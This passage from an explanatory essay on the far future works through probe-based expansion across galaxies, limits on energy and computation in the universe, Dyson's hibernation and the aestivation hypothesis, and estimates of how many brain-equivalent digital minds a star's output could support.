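5. Each probe slows down with a rocket and lands, probably on an asteroid.
6. It copies itself from local materials, builds a new swarm and launches a second wave to the other stars in that galaxy.

The probe's payload is a 30-gram self-replicating machine with its own AI. Most of the remaining mass is fuel for stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg paired three launch speeds with three kinds of rocket.

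| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket for stopping | nuclear fission | nuclear fusion | antimatter |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance, on today's map (light-years) | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Total energy | 1.1 × 10^29 J | 1.4 × 10^30 J | 5.3 × 10^29 J |
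| Time for the swarm to supply it | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

These times assume a swarm that turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and launchers that waste half of that power. Even the fusion version, which takes the most energy, needs only six hours.

Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. Their probes also coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A coasting probe launched at half the speed of light gets about half as far as a craft that keeps accelerating to maintain that speed.

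*Space races*, a follow-up study, describes the 2013 model as an existence proof that physics permits expansion on this scale. The proof depends on several machines that nobody has built, including the self-copying payload. Armstrong and Sandberg chose the payload's mass by looking at nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak using sunlight and soil. A payload that has to start an industry on an asteroid might be far heavier, so they repeated the calculation for a 500-tonne payload, based on a cautious design from 1980. The swarm would then need to save up energy for 900 to 11,000 years, which is still short compared with the journey. It is harder to be confident that such a machine would work after billions of years in space.

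Stopping a probe is also difficult. A rocket's change in speed depends on the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final mass, so a small loss of efficiency requires a lot more fuel. For the fission probe, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the reactor uses 90% of the energy available in its uranium. If it used only 45%, the probe's mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000. Launching the heavier probes would take five to six days of the swarm's power, which is still very little. Even with the 90% reactor, a rocket travelling at 80% of the speed of light would need a starting mass of 32 million tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out other ways to brake, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, and these could save most of the fuel.

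Dust is an even more serious problem. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about 10^-12 kg hits with the energy of a grenade. If a probe has cross-section A and travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for one to survive is

R = e^(dAρ)

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimetre and calculate that the most distant galaxies require about 31 probes, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust, or a cross-section of ten square centimetres, would raise the number to more than 700 trillion. The slower probes face less danger per square centimetre, but it is hard to see how they could be so thin. A 35-tonne bar of solid uranium with a cross-section of one square centimetre would be 18 kilometres long. Shields might help, but the design does not rely on them. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust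 and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design, and acknowledge that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group.

The estimate of launch energy could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting the conclusion, but a tenfold error about dust could ruin the plan. Forecasts about AI pay little attention to engineering details like these. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that, within a year or two of starting large-scale research, AI systems will probably develop spacecraft that approach the speed of light. It argues that people should think harder about what building such things would take.

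### Getting energy out of matter

Stars release very little of the energy in their matter. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10^30 kg, and by E = mc² its rest energy is 1.8 × 10^47 J. Over ten billion years it radiates 1.2 × 10^44 J, about 1/1,500 of its rest energy. Other processes could release much more from the same mass.

| Process | Share of rest energy released | Energy from one solar mass | Compared with sunlight |
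|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's light over ten billion years | 0.07% | 1.2 × 10^44 J | 1 |
| Fusing pure hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 1.3 × 10^45 J | 10 times |
| Matter spiralling into a black hole | 5.7% | 1.0 × 10^46 J | 85 times |
| Black hole evaporation | up to 100% | 1.8 × 10^47 J | 1,500 times |

The Sun also gets its energy from fusion, but it will use only about a tenth of its hydrogen, the part in and near its core, before it swells into a red giant. Controlled fusion could use the remaining hydrogen if somebody removed the gas from the star. But ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly, so reactor designers prefer two rarer forms, deuterium and tritium, whose fusion releases 0.375% of their rest energy, according to Armstrong and Sandberg.

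Matter can release much of its energy as it spirals into a black hole. The gas forms a disc, where friction heats it until it glows. Around a hole that does not spin, the gas has radiated 1 − √(8/9) of its rest energy, or 5.7%, by the time it reaches the innermost stable orbit. It then falls in, and the remaining energy can't be collected this way. Gas can orbit closer to a spinning hole and in theory release up to 42%. Quasars release energy this way on a huge scale. A civilization would need a suitable hole, a way to feed stars into it, and collectors that survive the radiation.

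In theory, an evaporating black hole releases the energy it has absorbed, though nobody has observed this. The timing is difficult because a black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. A one-kilogram hole disappears almost instantly, while a million-tonne hole lasts for years and one with the mass of the Sun lasts more than 10^60 years. A million-tonne hole would provide a convenient amount of power, but it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton, so pushing new matter into it would be extremely difficult. Some of its energy would also escape as neutrinos, which pass through almost anything.

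If a civilization could use the discs of matter around black holes, it would get as much energy from one star's matter as from the light of 85 stars. By comparison, raising the launch speed of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes from 80% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by little more than five. Converting matter to energy this efficiently would also weaken the case for hurrying because, as Ord points out, the starlight lost before the probes arrived would be a negligible part of the energy supply.

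Much of the energy and matter within the horizon may be unusable. Ord puts the total energy there at about 10^70 J, of which 69% is dark energy, which nobody knows how to extract. Of the matter, 98% is either dark matter, which barely interacts with anything, or thin gas between the galaxies. The remaining 2%, which includes the stars and planets, has a rest energy of about 6 × 10^67 J.

### Three totals for the whole universe

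Writers often quote one of three figures for how much computing the universe allows. The smallest is Bostrom's estimate of the cosmic endowment, which is at least 10^85 operations according to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of his book. This total assumes about 10^20 stars, each with a swarm that performs 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years. That rate is close to Wright's maximum for a swarm at 300 K. Bostrom is therefore counting future bit erasures powered by starlight alone, and assuming that no other civilization has claimed the stars first.

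To find an upper limit on computation, Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation, for example by making tiny black holes, and beam the energy home.

- The energy can get back only from within half the horizon distance, which encloses an eighth of the volume.
- The expansion of space stretches the returning radiation, leaving on average an eighth of its energy.
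- The home computer therefore collects a sixty-fourth of the rest energy of the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 J.

They then divide this energy by the Landauer limit at the lowest temperature that space will ever reach. An accelerating universe does not cool to absolute zero, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at a temperature of

T = ħH/2πk

where H is the rate of expansion. This is about 3 × 10^-30 K, and the result is 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

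In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. He takes the rest energy of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled in that time, applies the Margolus–Levitin limit on changes per second, and multiplies by the age of the universe. He counts every possible change of state as an operation, including collisions of particles in empty space. He estimates that all human-made computers up to about 2001 had performed no more than around 10^31 operations.

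| | Future operations using starlight | Future bits processed by one observer | Operations since the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4 × 10^64 J | 3.5 × 10^67 J | about 10^68 J |
| Operations or bits per joule | 3.5 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^52 | about 10^52 |
| Total | 10^85 | 10^120 | 10^120 |

Bostrom's total is 35 orders of magnitude below Krauss and Starkman's. Three of these come from energy, since turning matter into radiation releases about a thousand times as much as the starlight he counts. The other 32 come from temperature, because the Landauer limit is 10^32 times lower at 3 × 10^-30 K than at 300 K. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, find that one solar mass, wholly converted into energy, is enough to process about 7 × 10^69 bits at the present temperature of space, 2.7 K, and about 10^100 bits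 at its final temperature. Waiting for the universe to cool could therefore increase the total far more than reaching extra galaxies would, if the hardware could take advantage of the lower temperature.

The other two totals, Lloyd's for the past and Krauss and Starkman's for the future, agree because they come from similar calculations. Lloyd multiplies an energy by the age of the universe and divides by ħ. Krauss and Starkman divide an energy of similar size by kT. Since kT is ħH/2π and 1/H is close to the present age of the universe, this has nearly the same effect. But Lloyd's operations do not use up any energy, whereas processing Krauss and Starkman's bits turns it into heat.

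The ceiling of 10^120 bits is also less universal than the title of their paper suggests. It includes the energy of dark matter, without which it would be about six times lower. It also applies to a single observer who collects everything in one place. If each cluster of galaxies converted its own matter and computed separately, the combined total could be around 10^122 bits, though no one could ever gather the results. Like Wright's maximum for a swarm, the ceiling does not apply to reversible computing. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilization can recover only a finite amount of energy and so cannot last forever. The only exception they left open was computing that gives off almost no heat.

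## Whether to compute now or wait for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe gets colder as it expands. A civilization with a fixed stock of energy might therefore compute more by using it slowly or saving it for later. *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) extends this idea, arguing that a finite amount of energy could support thought forever.

### Dyson's hibernation scheme

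Dyson assumed that a mind depends on how its matter is arranged, not on what the matter is, so life could move out of flesh and into materials that work in the cold. He also assumed a scaling law: if a creature is copied with its internal energies and the surrounding temperature all reduced by the same factor, the copy has the same thoughts, but more slowly by that factor. A mind rebuilt for 150 K would then think half as fast as the original at 300 K.

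Each moment of thought, which lasts about a second at human speed, then produces a fixed amount of entropy. A person gives off about 200 W of heat at 300 K, which is about 10^23 bits of entropy per moment, and Dyson put the figure for humanity at 10^33 bits. The heat per moment is proportional to the temperature T, so a society at half the temperature gets twice as many moments from each joule. The number of moments per second is also proportional to T, so power is proportional to T².

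A society that cooled steadily would eventually be unable to get rid of its heat. The most power that a given number of electrons can radiate falls as the cube of the temperature, which is faster than the society's power use falls. For humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere contains, this limit would equal power use at about 10^-21 K. Below that temperature the society could not run continuously, so its power use would have a minimum and any finite energy store would run out.

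Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society is awake for only a fraction g of the time but radiates heat continuously, which makes its minimum temperature proportional to g. Let t be the age of the universe as a multiple of its present age.

- Both g and T fall as t^(−3/8).
- Moments of thought accumulate at a rate proportional to gT, or t^(−3/4). The integral from 1 to t is 4(t^(1/4) − 1), which grows without limit.
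- Average power is proportional to gT², or t^(−9/8). The integral from 1 to infinity is 8.

The society therefore needs only eight times the energy it would use by running at today's power for the present age of the universe. Dyson calculated 6 × 10^30 J for humanity, which the Sun radiates in about four and a half hours (Dyson says eight hours). The thoughts come ever more slowly, and in the long run the total elapsed time must grow sixteenfold for the number of thoughts to double. Any exponent above 1/3 and up to 1/2 would also work.

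Dyson thought immortality with a finite memory would be unsatisfying. Because a finite number of atoms can hold only a finite number of digital bits, he suggested analogue memories, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, the number of digits the angle can record grows, but only as the logarithm of time.

### The lowest temperature of an expanding universe

Dyson's sum requires a background that cools towards absolute zero. If dark energy has a constant density (a cosmological constant), the background stops cooling at the temperature of the horizon's faint radiation, ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate. If distances double every 12 billion years, H is 1.8 × 10^-18 per second and this temperature is 2.2 × 10^-30 K. Sandberg and colleagues give 2.67 × 10^-30 K, which matches today's slightly faster expansion.

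Krauss and Starkman pointed out that this rules out Dyson's scheme. A radiator cannot cool below the background temperature without a refrigerator, so each moment of thought needs a minimum amount of energy. For a society of 10^33 bits per moment, that minimum is 2.6 × 10^-20 J. Dyson's 6 × 10^30 J would be enough for about 2 × 10^50 moments, compared with the 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang, and then thought would stop. The horizon's radiation can't serve as fuel, because cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it takes more energy than the warming returns.

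They also argued that hibernation fails in any expanding universe. Waking the sleepers requires an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Radiators also stop working once the thermal energy kT is smaller than the gaps between their energy levels.

Reversible computing avoids the minimum energy per step, but Krauss and Starkman deny that it would allow endless thought. With a finite memory, a civilization that never erased old records could only rearrange the same data, and a machine with n bits must eventually repeat itself because it has only 2^n states. The repetition could be far off, since *Negentropy Overrated?*, a discussion forum post, estimates that reversible computers could run for 10^(10^25) clock cycles if nothing else went wrong. The limit on distinct thoughts is therefore separate from, and much larger than, the limit that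 the lowest temperature sets on erasures.

### The aestivation hypothesis

Even if thought cannot last forever, waiting could still increase the total amount of thought. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations are aestivating (sleeping through a hot season) to answer the Fermi question of why we see no sign of anyone else.

The gain from waiting is the ratio of the starting temperature to the final one. Cooling from 2.7 K to 2.67 × 10^-30 K lowers the Landauer limit by a factor of 10^30, so a joule could erase 4 × 10^52 bits instead of 4 × 10^22. The rest energy of the Earth could then power about a hundred times as many erasures as all the matter in the observable universe could now. Cooling by a factor of 10^30 takes about a hundred halvings of the temperature. At one halving every 12 billion years, that is 1.2 trillion years; Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4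 trillion.

A working civilization could not get the full factor in any reasonable time, because its own waste heat would warm it. Sandberg and colleagues consider one that fills a sphere 50 megaparsecs (160 million light-years) in radius. A single watt of waste heat would keep it at 3 × 10^-11 K, ten billion billion times the final temperature of space. The table is based on their examples, in which the civilization converts the ordinary matter of a galaxy supercluster into about 2 × 10^62 J of energy.

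| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | – | – | 10^85 | 1 |
| 8 × 10^-6 K | 6 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 300 million |
| near 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | about 10^130 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

Sandberg and colleagues print 10^80 erasures in the second row, but their own power, time and temperature give 10^90. That row describes a civilization that has to finish before its protons decay, if protons decay at all. In the last row, the heat from a single erasure takes 10^17 years to radiate away. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling would not make memory more reliable. They estimate that the cosmic background will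 reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would allow 300 million times as many erasures from the same energy, which is 22 orders of magnitude short of the headline figure.

As an answer to the Fermi question, the hypothesis makes six assumptions.

1. Some civilizations matured long before humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that no faction starts early.
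4. They can keep control of their territory.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. A sleeping civilization is nearly invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss all six, and consider the third and fourth the hardest to judge. They also assume that a civilization values computing whose energy use depends on temperature, and that the cosmic background is the best place to put the entropy from erased bits. Ćirković and Bradbury had already written in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that the universe itself is the most efficient heat reservoir.

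### Putting entropy somewhere else

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute that premise in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They count resources in negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its energy. Erasing one bit of memory uses up one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

Bennett and colleagues first built a model in which waiting does help. It consists of a memory full of random bits, a store of energy, a machine that erases bits, and a background that cools over time. The store can do a lot of work but cannot absorb any entropy, so all the entropy from the memory must go into the background as heat. Erasing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the background temperature, so a civilization that waits for T to fall can erase more bits with the same store. Bennett and colleagues object that real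 stores are rarely like this, because most have parts that are not in equilibrium with one another and can therefore absorb entropy themselves.

Two blocks of iron show the difference. Suppose each has a heat capacity of 1,000 J/K, which takes a little over two kilograms, and one is at 400 K while the other is at 200 K. An ideal engine runs on the heat flowing between them. It drives a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler block. The process stops when both blocks are at 300 K. No energy has left, but the entropy of the blocks has risen by

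1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 118 J/K

or 1.2 × 10^25 bits, which is the number of bits erased. The temperature of the background does not enter the calculation.

The civilization can still use the heat in the blocks when the universe is colder. Bennett and colleagues give a formula for the number of bits that a body with heat capacity C and temperature T_R can erase if it cools to the background temperature T:

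N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For the two blocks, it gives 1.2 × 10^25 fewer erasures if both start at 300 K than if one starts at 400 K and the other at 200 K, whatever the value of T. Each bit erased today therefore reduces the later total by one bit, not by 10^30. Hanson, an economist, says in his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

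However, the later total is far larger. At 2.67 × 10^-30 K, the formula gives about 2 × 10^58 erasures for the pair, although this wrongly assumes that iron keeps its heat capacity at such temperatures. The reply removes the reason to stay idle, but most of the possible erasures are still in the far future.

Computing early does reduce the total number of bit erasures if the civilization sends its heat into open space. If it has a single block at 300 K with heat capacity C, and no cooler block to use, running an engine between the block and today's background gives about 105 × C/(k ln 2) erasures and leaves the block at 2.7 K. Continuing to run the engine as the background cools further adds almost nothing, because the erasures in each small step depend on the square of the drop in temperature. Keeping the block insulated until the background had finished cooling would give 10^32 × C/(k ln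 2) erasures.

A civilization can therefore benefit from waiting once it has brought everything it controls to one temperature. But while there is still matter to take over, Bennett and colleagues suggest, it could use a little of that matter to build an insulated box, let the box fill with background radiation, and put its entropy there. The civilization still controls that entropy, so it can reverse the step later. It has to put its entropy into open space only after it has taken over all the matter it can reach, and at that point it does better to wait.

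The boxes would have to be enormous. A cubic metre of background radiation holds about two billion bits of entropy, and doubling its temperature makes room for 15 billion more. A swarm around the Sun that erased bits at Wright's maximum rate for 300 K would fill a cubic box 15 au on a side every second. The argument is thermodynamically sound, but a large civilization would need to store entropy much more densely.

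Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised the hypothesis fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is an exchange on the Extropians mailing list three years before their paper came out. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the cosmic background, and suspected that making a store of negentropy would take more free energy now than in the far future. Hanson (2014) answered in the same thread that a store works like a large memory filled with zeros, and that erasing a bit means swapping it for one of them. Sandberg's suspicion is reasonable if a civilization has to make its stores. It is much weaker if stores already exist, as they do wherever a hot body is near a cold one. The 2017 paper briefly allows for natural stores but does not consider how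 many there are.

### Black holes as stores for entropy

A black hole can hold far more entropy than any ordinary object of the same mass. It is also very cold, and gets colder as it gets heavier. In *the ultimate refrigerator*, Dai (1997) proposed using black holes to cool computers. A black hole with the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10^-8 K, and erasing a bit at that temperature takes 44 million times less energy than at 2.7 K.

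Hanson (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, objected that cold erasure has no advantage. If it did, one could erase bits at a low temperature, turn them back into random bits at a high one, and gain free energy from every cycle. But that cycle is an ordinary heat engine, which uses up the difference between hot and cold. Dai replied that free energy F yields at most F/T of negentropy, where T is the temperature of the sink that absorbs the energy. Both points are correct. A bit of negentropy always erases one bit, but a joule of free energy can erase more bits when the sink is colder. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that black holes already offer such a sink, and estimate that holes of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years.

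| Mass of the hole | Temperature | Entropy it holds | Bits its energy could erase at 2.67 × 10^-30 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 6 × 10^-8 K | 10^77 bits | 10^100 |
| A billion Suns | 6 × 10^-17 K | 10^95 bits | 10^109 |

A civilization that stores entropy in a black hole can later recover the energy that goes in with it. *Life under a black sun* (2016) describes a hypothetical planet whose inhabitants take energy from the warm sky and send their waste heat into a black hole. Once the sky is colder than the hole, the hole becomes a source of heat. In the ideal case, a civilization could fill the hole with entropy now and use its energy later, losing only 10^77 of the 10^100 erasures in the first row. This supports Bennett and colleagues' argument, because a black hole is a reservoir that can absorb entropy at any time.

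Sandberg (1997) replied to Dai that a black hole can absorb heat only slowly because its area is limited. At 10^-8 K, a hole of a billion solar masses could absorb the radiation from about 4 × 10^18 erasures a second, which an ideal computer at room temperature could perform with 13 milliwatts. At 1 K the hole could handle 4 × 10^42 erasures a second, but the energy needed for each would fall only to about a third of what it is at 2.7 K. Large holes are also slow to build and to draw energy from. In 2014 Hanson thought this, rather than the falling temperature of space, would determine when civilizations spend most of their negentropy. *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023) argues more optimistically that any sufficiently long-lived civilization would end up computing with black holes because of their capacity.

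### What waiting would involve

Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their light. Dust absorbing and re-emitting starlight is the largest source of entropy in the present universe apart from the formation of black holes, according to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016). A civilization that ran its computers on this light would lose nothing later, since the light would otherwise escape. Even one that planned to save its matter for a colder age would therefore have good reason to build swarms now.

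Sandberg and colleagues reply that stars turn so little of their mass into light that a civilization able to convert matter into energy could ignore the loss. The loss would be serious for a civilization limited to fusion, which would have to capture the light and somehow store it, or put out the stars to save their hydrogen. Astronomers would probably notice if either were done on a large scale.

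The expansion of space also puts matter out of reach, so a civilization waiting for a colder universe has reason to gather matter early. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster before the rest became unreachable, though more than 90% of the reachable mass would be lost or used up in the process. This would involve moving galaxies, which would be very visible, and nobody has seen it happen. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators nearby either care only about their own region or do not mind whether their distant parts stay in contact.

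The remaining matter must then survive for over a trillion years. Machines would have to repair the stores, watch for leaks and guard against rivals. Garrett points out that these machines have to compute during the wait, so even a sleeping civilization would give off some waste heat. Sandberg and colleagues expect the amount to be small. They also cite a result that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backup copies at a logarithmic rate.

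Bennett and colleagues question whether waiting would physically work at all. No insulation is perfect, and heat passes to the background more and more slowly as the background radiation thins out. Their own model and the original hypothesis could both fail if a finite region contains too little of this radiation to act as an unlimited heat sink. Computing slowly is a safer way to save energy, so Hanson advises aliens to start as soon as possible but run slowly.

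Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on a civilization's patience as much as on physics. A gain of 10^30 after 1.4 trillion years is a return of about one part in 20 billion per year, so a civilization that discounts the future by more than that should not wait so long. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a reward 10^30 times as large is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about 7,000 years. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a mature civilization would face few dangers, and that its members could pause their minds so that they experience no delay. Pausing would not remove the risk of loss, however. If a store had a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed each year, the probability that it would last 1.4 trillion years would be about 10^-608.

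## How many digital minds the energy could support

To convert a star's power into a number of minds, we need a value for C, the computing rate of one mind. Writers usually set C to the equivalent of one human brain. Nobody can measure that rate directly because brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Estimating a brain's computing rate

Carlsmith (2020) arrived at that range in an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which he summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. His aim was to find what computing rate would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He most trusts the one that adds up the signals between brain cells.

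1. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected at 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses.
2. Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He expects learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to fit within the same range, mostly because they are slower or less precise, though he is least sure about learning.

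Another method estimates the brain's computation from a task that computers already do. The image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. In Carlsmith's middle case, matching human vision fully would take 100 times as much, and the brain spends 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity on the task. These figures give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the multiplier and the percentage "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Comparing the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

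Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He estimates how much computation is sufficient, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since a bridge might be built with fewer.

Later estimates tend to be higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because brains are known to be very efficient. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing and by a neuron's maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's upper estimate of the average firing rate, once a second,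 the same calculation would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside his range.

### Copying a brain in more detail

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one.

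The computing rate needed to emulate a brain depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for several levels in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Individual neurons and synapses | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Electrical activity in small sections of each neuron | 10^22 | 10^16 |
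| Chemical concentrations in each section | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

According to AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap found the levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s most plausible.

The second row covers much the same events as Carlsmith's main method but gives a higher rate. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives, while Carlsmith counts only the signals. (The roadmap's own inputs, 10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP per update, multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure.)

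Nobody yet knows which level is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question and list glial cells, hormones and direct electrical connections between neurons among the features that may matter. Even very small nervous systems have been hard to simulate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), notes that no simulated worm had behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce some specific behaviours.

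### The Sun's output in minds

The table divides the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10^26 W, by the power one mind would need under three assumptions about hardware. The first and last rows assume that matching a human brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Hardware | Power per mind | Minds at one time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips of 2026, at 10^12 FLOP/J | 10,000 W | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Machines as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 1.9 × 10^25 |
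| The Landauer limit at 300 K, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 0.03 W | 1.3 × 10^28 |

The first row is the Type II level of Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale, which restates Kardashev's energy levels as computing capacity. Under the same assumptions, Type I supports 10^12 brain-equivalents and Type III 4 × 10^33.

The middle row assumes only that engineers could build a mind that runs on as little power as a brain does, so it needs no estimate of the brain's computing rate. On the brain's 20 W, a machine at the Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per FLOP could perform about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If a mind needs more than that, conventional digital hardware can never run it on 20 W, and only reversible computing or a different kind of machine could. The roadmap's two most detailed plausible levels require far more.

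The next table shows how much the choice of C matters.

| Computing rate per mind (FLOP/s) | Minds on 2026 chips | Minds at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low end) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| 10^16 (Sharma's central value) | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith's high end) | 3.8 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10^22 (electrical emulation) | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
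| 10^25 (chemical emulation) | 3.8 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^19 |

Within Carlsmith's range, hardware efficiency affects the result most. Going from present chips to the Landauer limit multiplies the number of minds by 350,000, while C can change it by a factor of 10,000. The share of power used for computing can change it by a factor of 500 over Sharma's range. If only a detailed emulation would count as a mind, C matters most, because the three levels the workshop favoured differ in C by a factor of ten million.

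Even the smallest number in the table, 38 trillion, is over 300 times the 117 billion people who have ever lived. It would fall below 117 billion only if the civilization also spent less than about 0.3% of its power on computing.

### What the count leaves out

A mind also needs memory. If each one needed 10^16 bytes, the 1.3 × 10^28 minds possible at the Landauer limit would need about 10^45 bits. That memory would weigh about a tenth as much as the asteroid Ceres if each bit took one atomic nucleus, or as much as 17 Earths if each bit took a million atoms. A civilization with very efficient processors could therefore run out of material for memory before it ran out of power.

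Moving data in and out of memory is already a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the connections between chips, not processing power, are the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip peaks at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, enough processing power for five brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. But it reads only 2.2 × 10^13 bytes a second from memory, so it would take about six minutes to read the 8 × 10^15 bytes that describe one brain's synapses. Even reading only the synapses where a signal arrives, at eight bytes each, would take between 4 and 360 chips to run a single brain at human speed.

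Digital minds also need simulated surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, mostly for vision, which Sandberg and Bostrom consider negligible beside a detailed emulation. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the environment would add 3% to the computing needs of a mind that requires 10^16 FLOP/s, but it would take thirty times as much computing as a mind that requires 10^13, the low end of Carlsmith's range. At that low end, the energy would therefore support far fewer minds than the table shows, unless they shared their surroundings or had simpler ones.

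Running each mind on three machines at once, so that two can outvote a faulty one, triples the power per mind and cuts the number of minds to a third. Stored backups need memory but very little power. The energy needed for repairs depends on the swarm's mass. Suppose its parts last ten years and replacing a kilogram takes 10^9 J. A swarm at 300 K made of Garrett's thin film would then need less than 0.002% of the Sun's output for repairs, while one as heavy per square metre as Turyshev's radiators would need nearly 2%.

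The number of minds also depends on how fast they run. One mind running a thousand times faster than a human takes as much power as a thousand minds at human speed, but only a thousandth of the memory. A civilization short of matter might therefore prefer fewer, faster minds, although these are harder to cool and signal delays are longer relative to their speed of thought.

It may not be clear what to count as one mind. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) points out that a single model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts these as a hundred because each has its own relationship with a user.

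### Lives lost by delay

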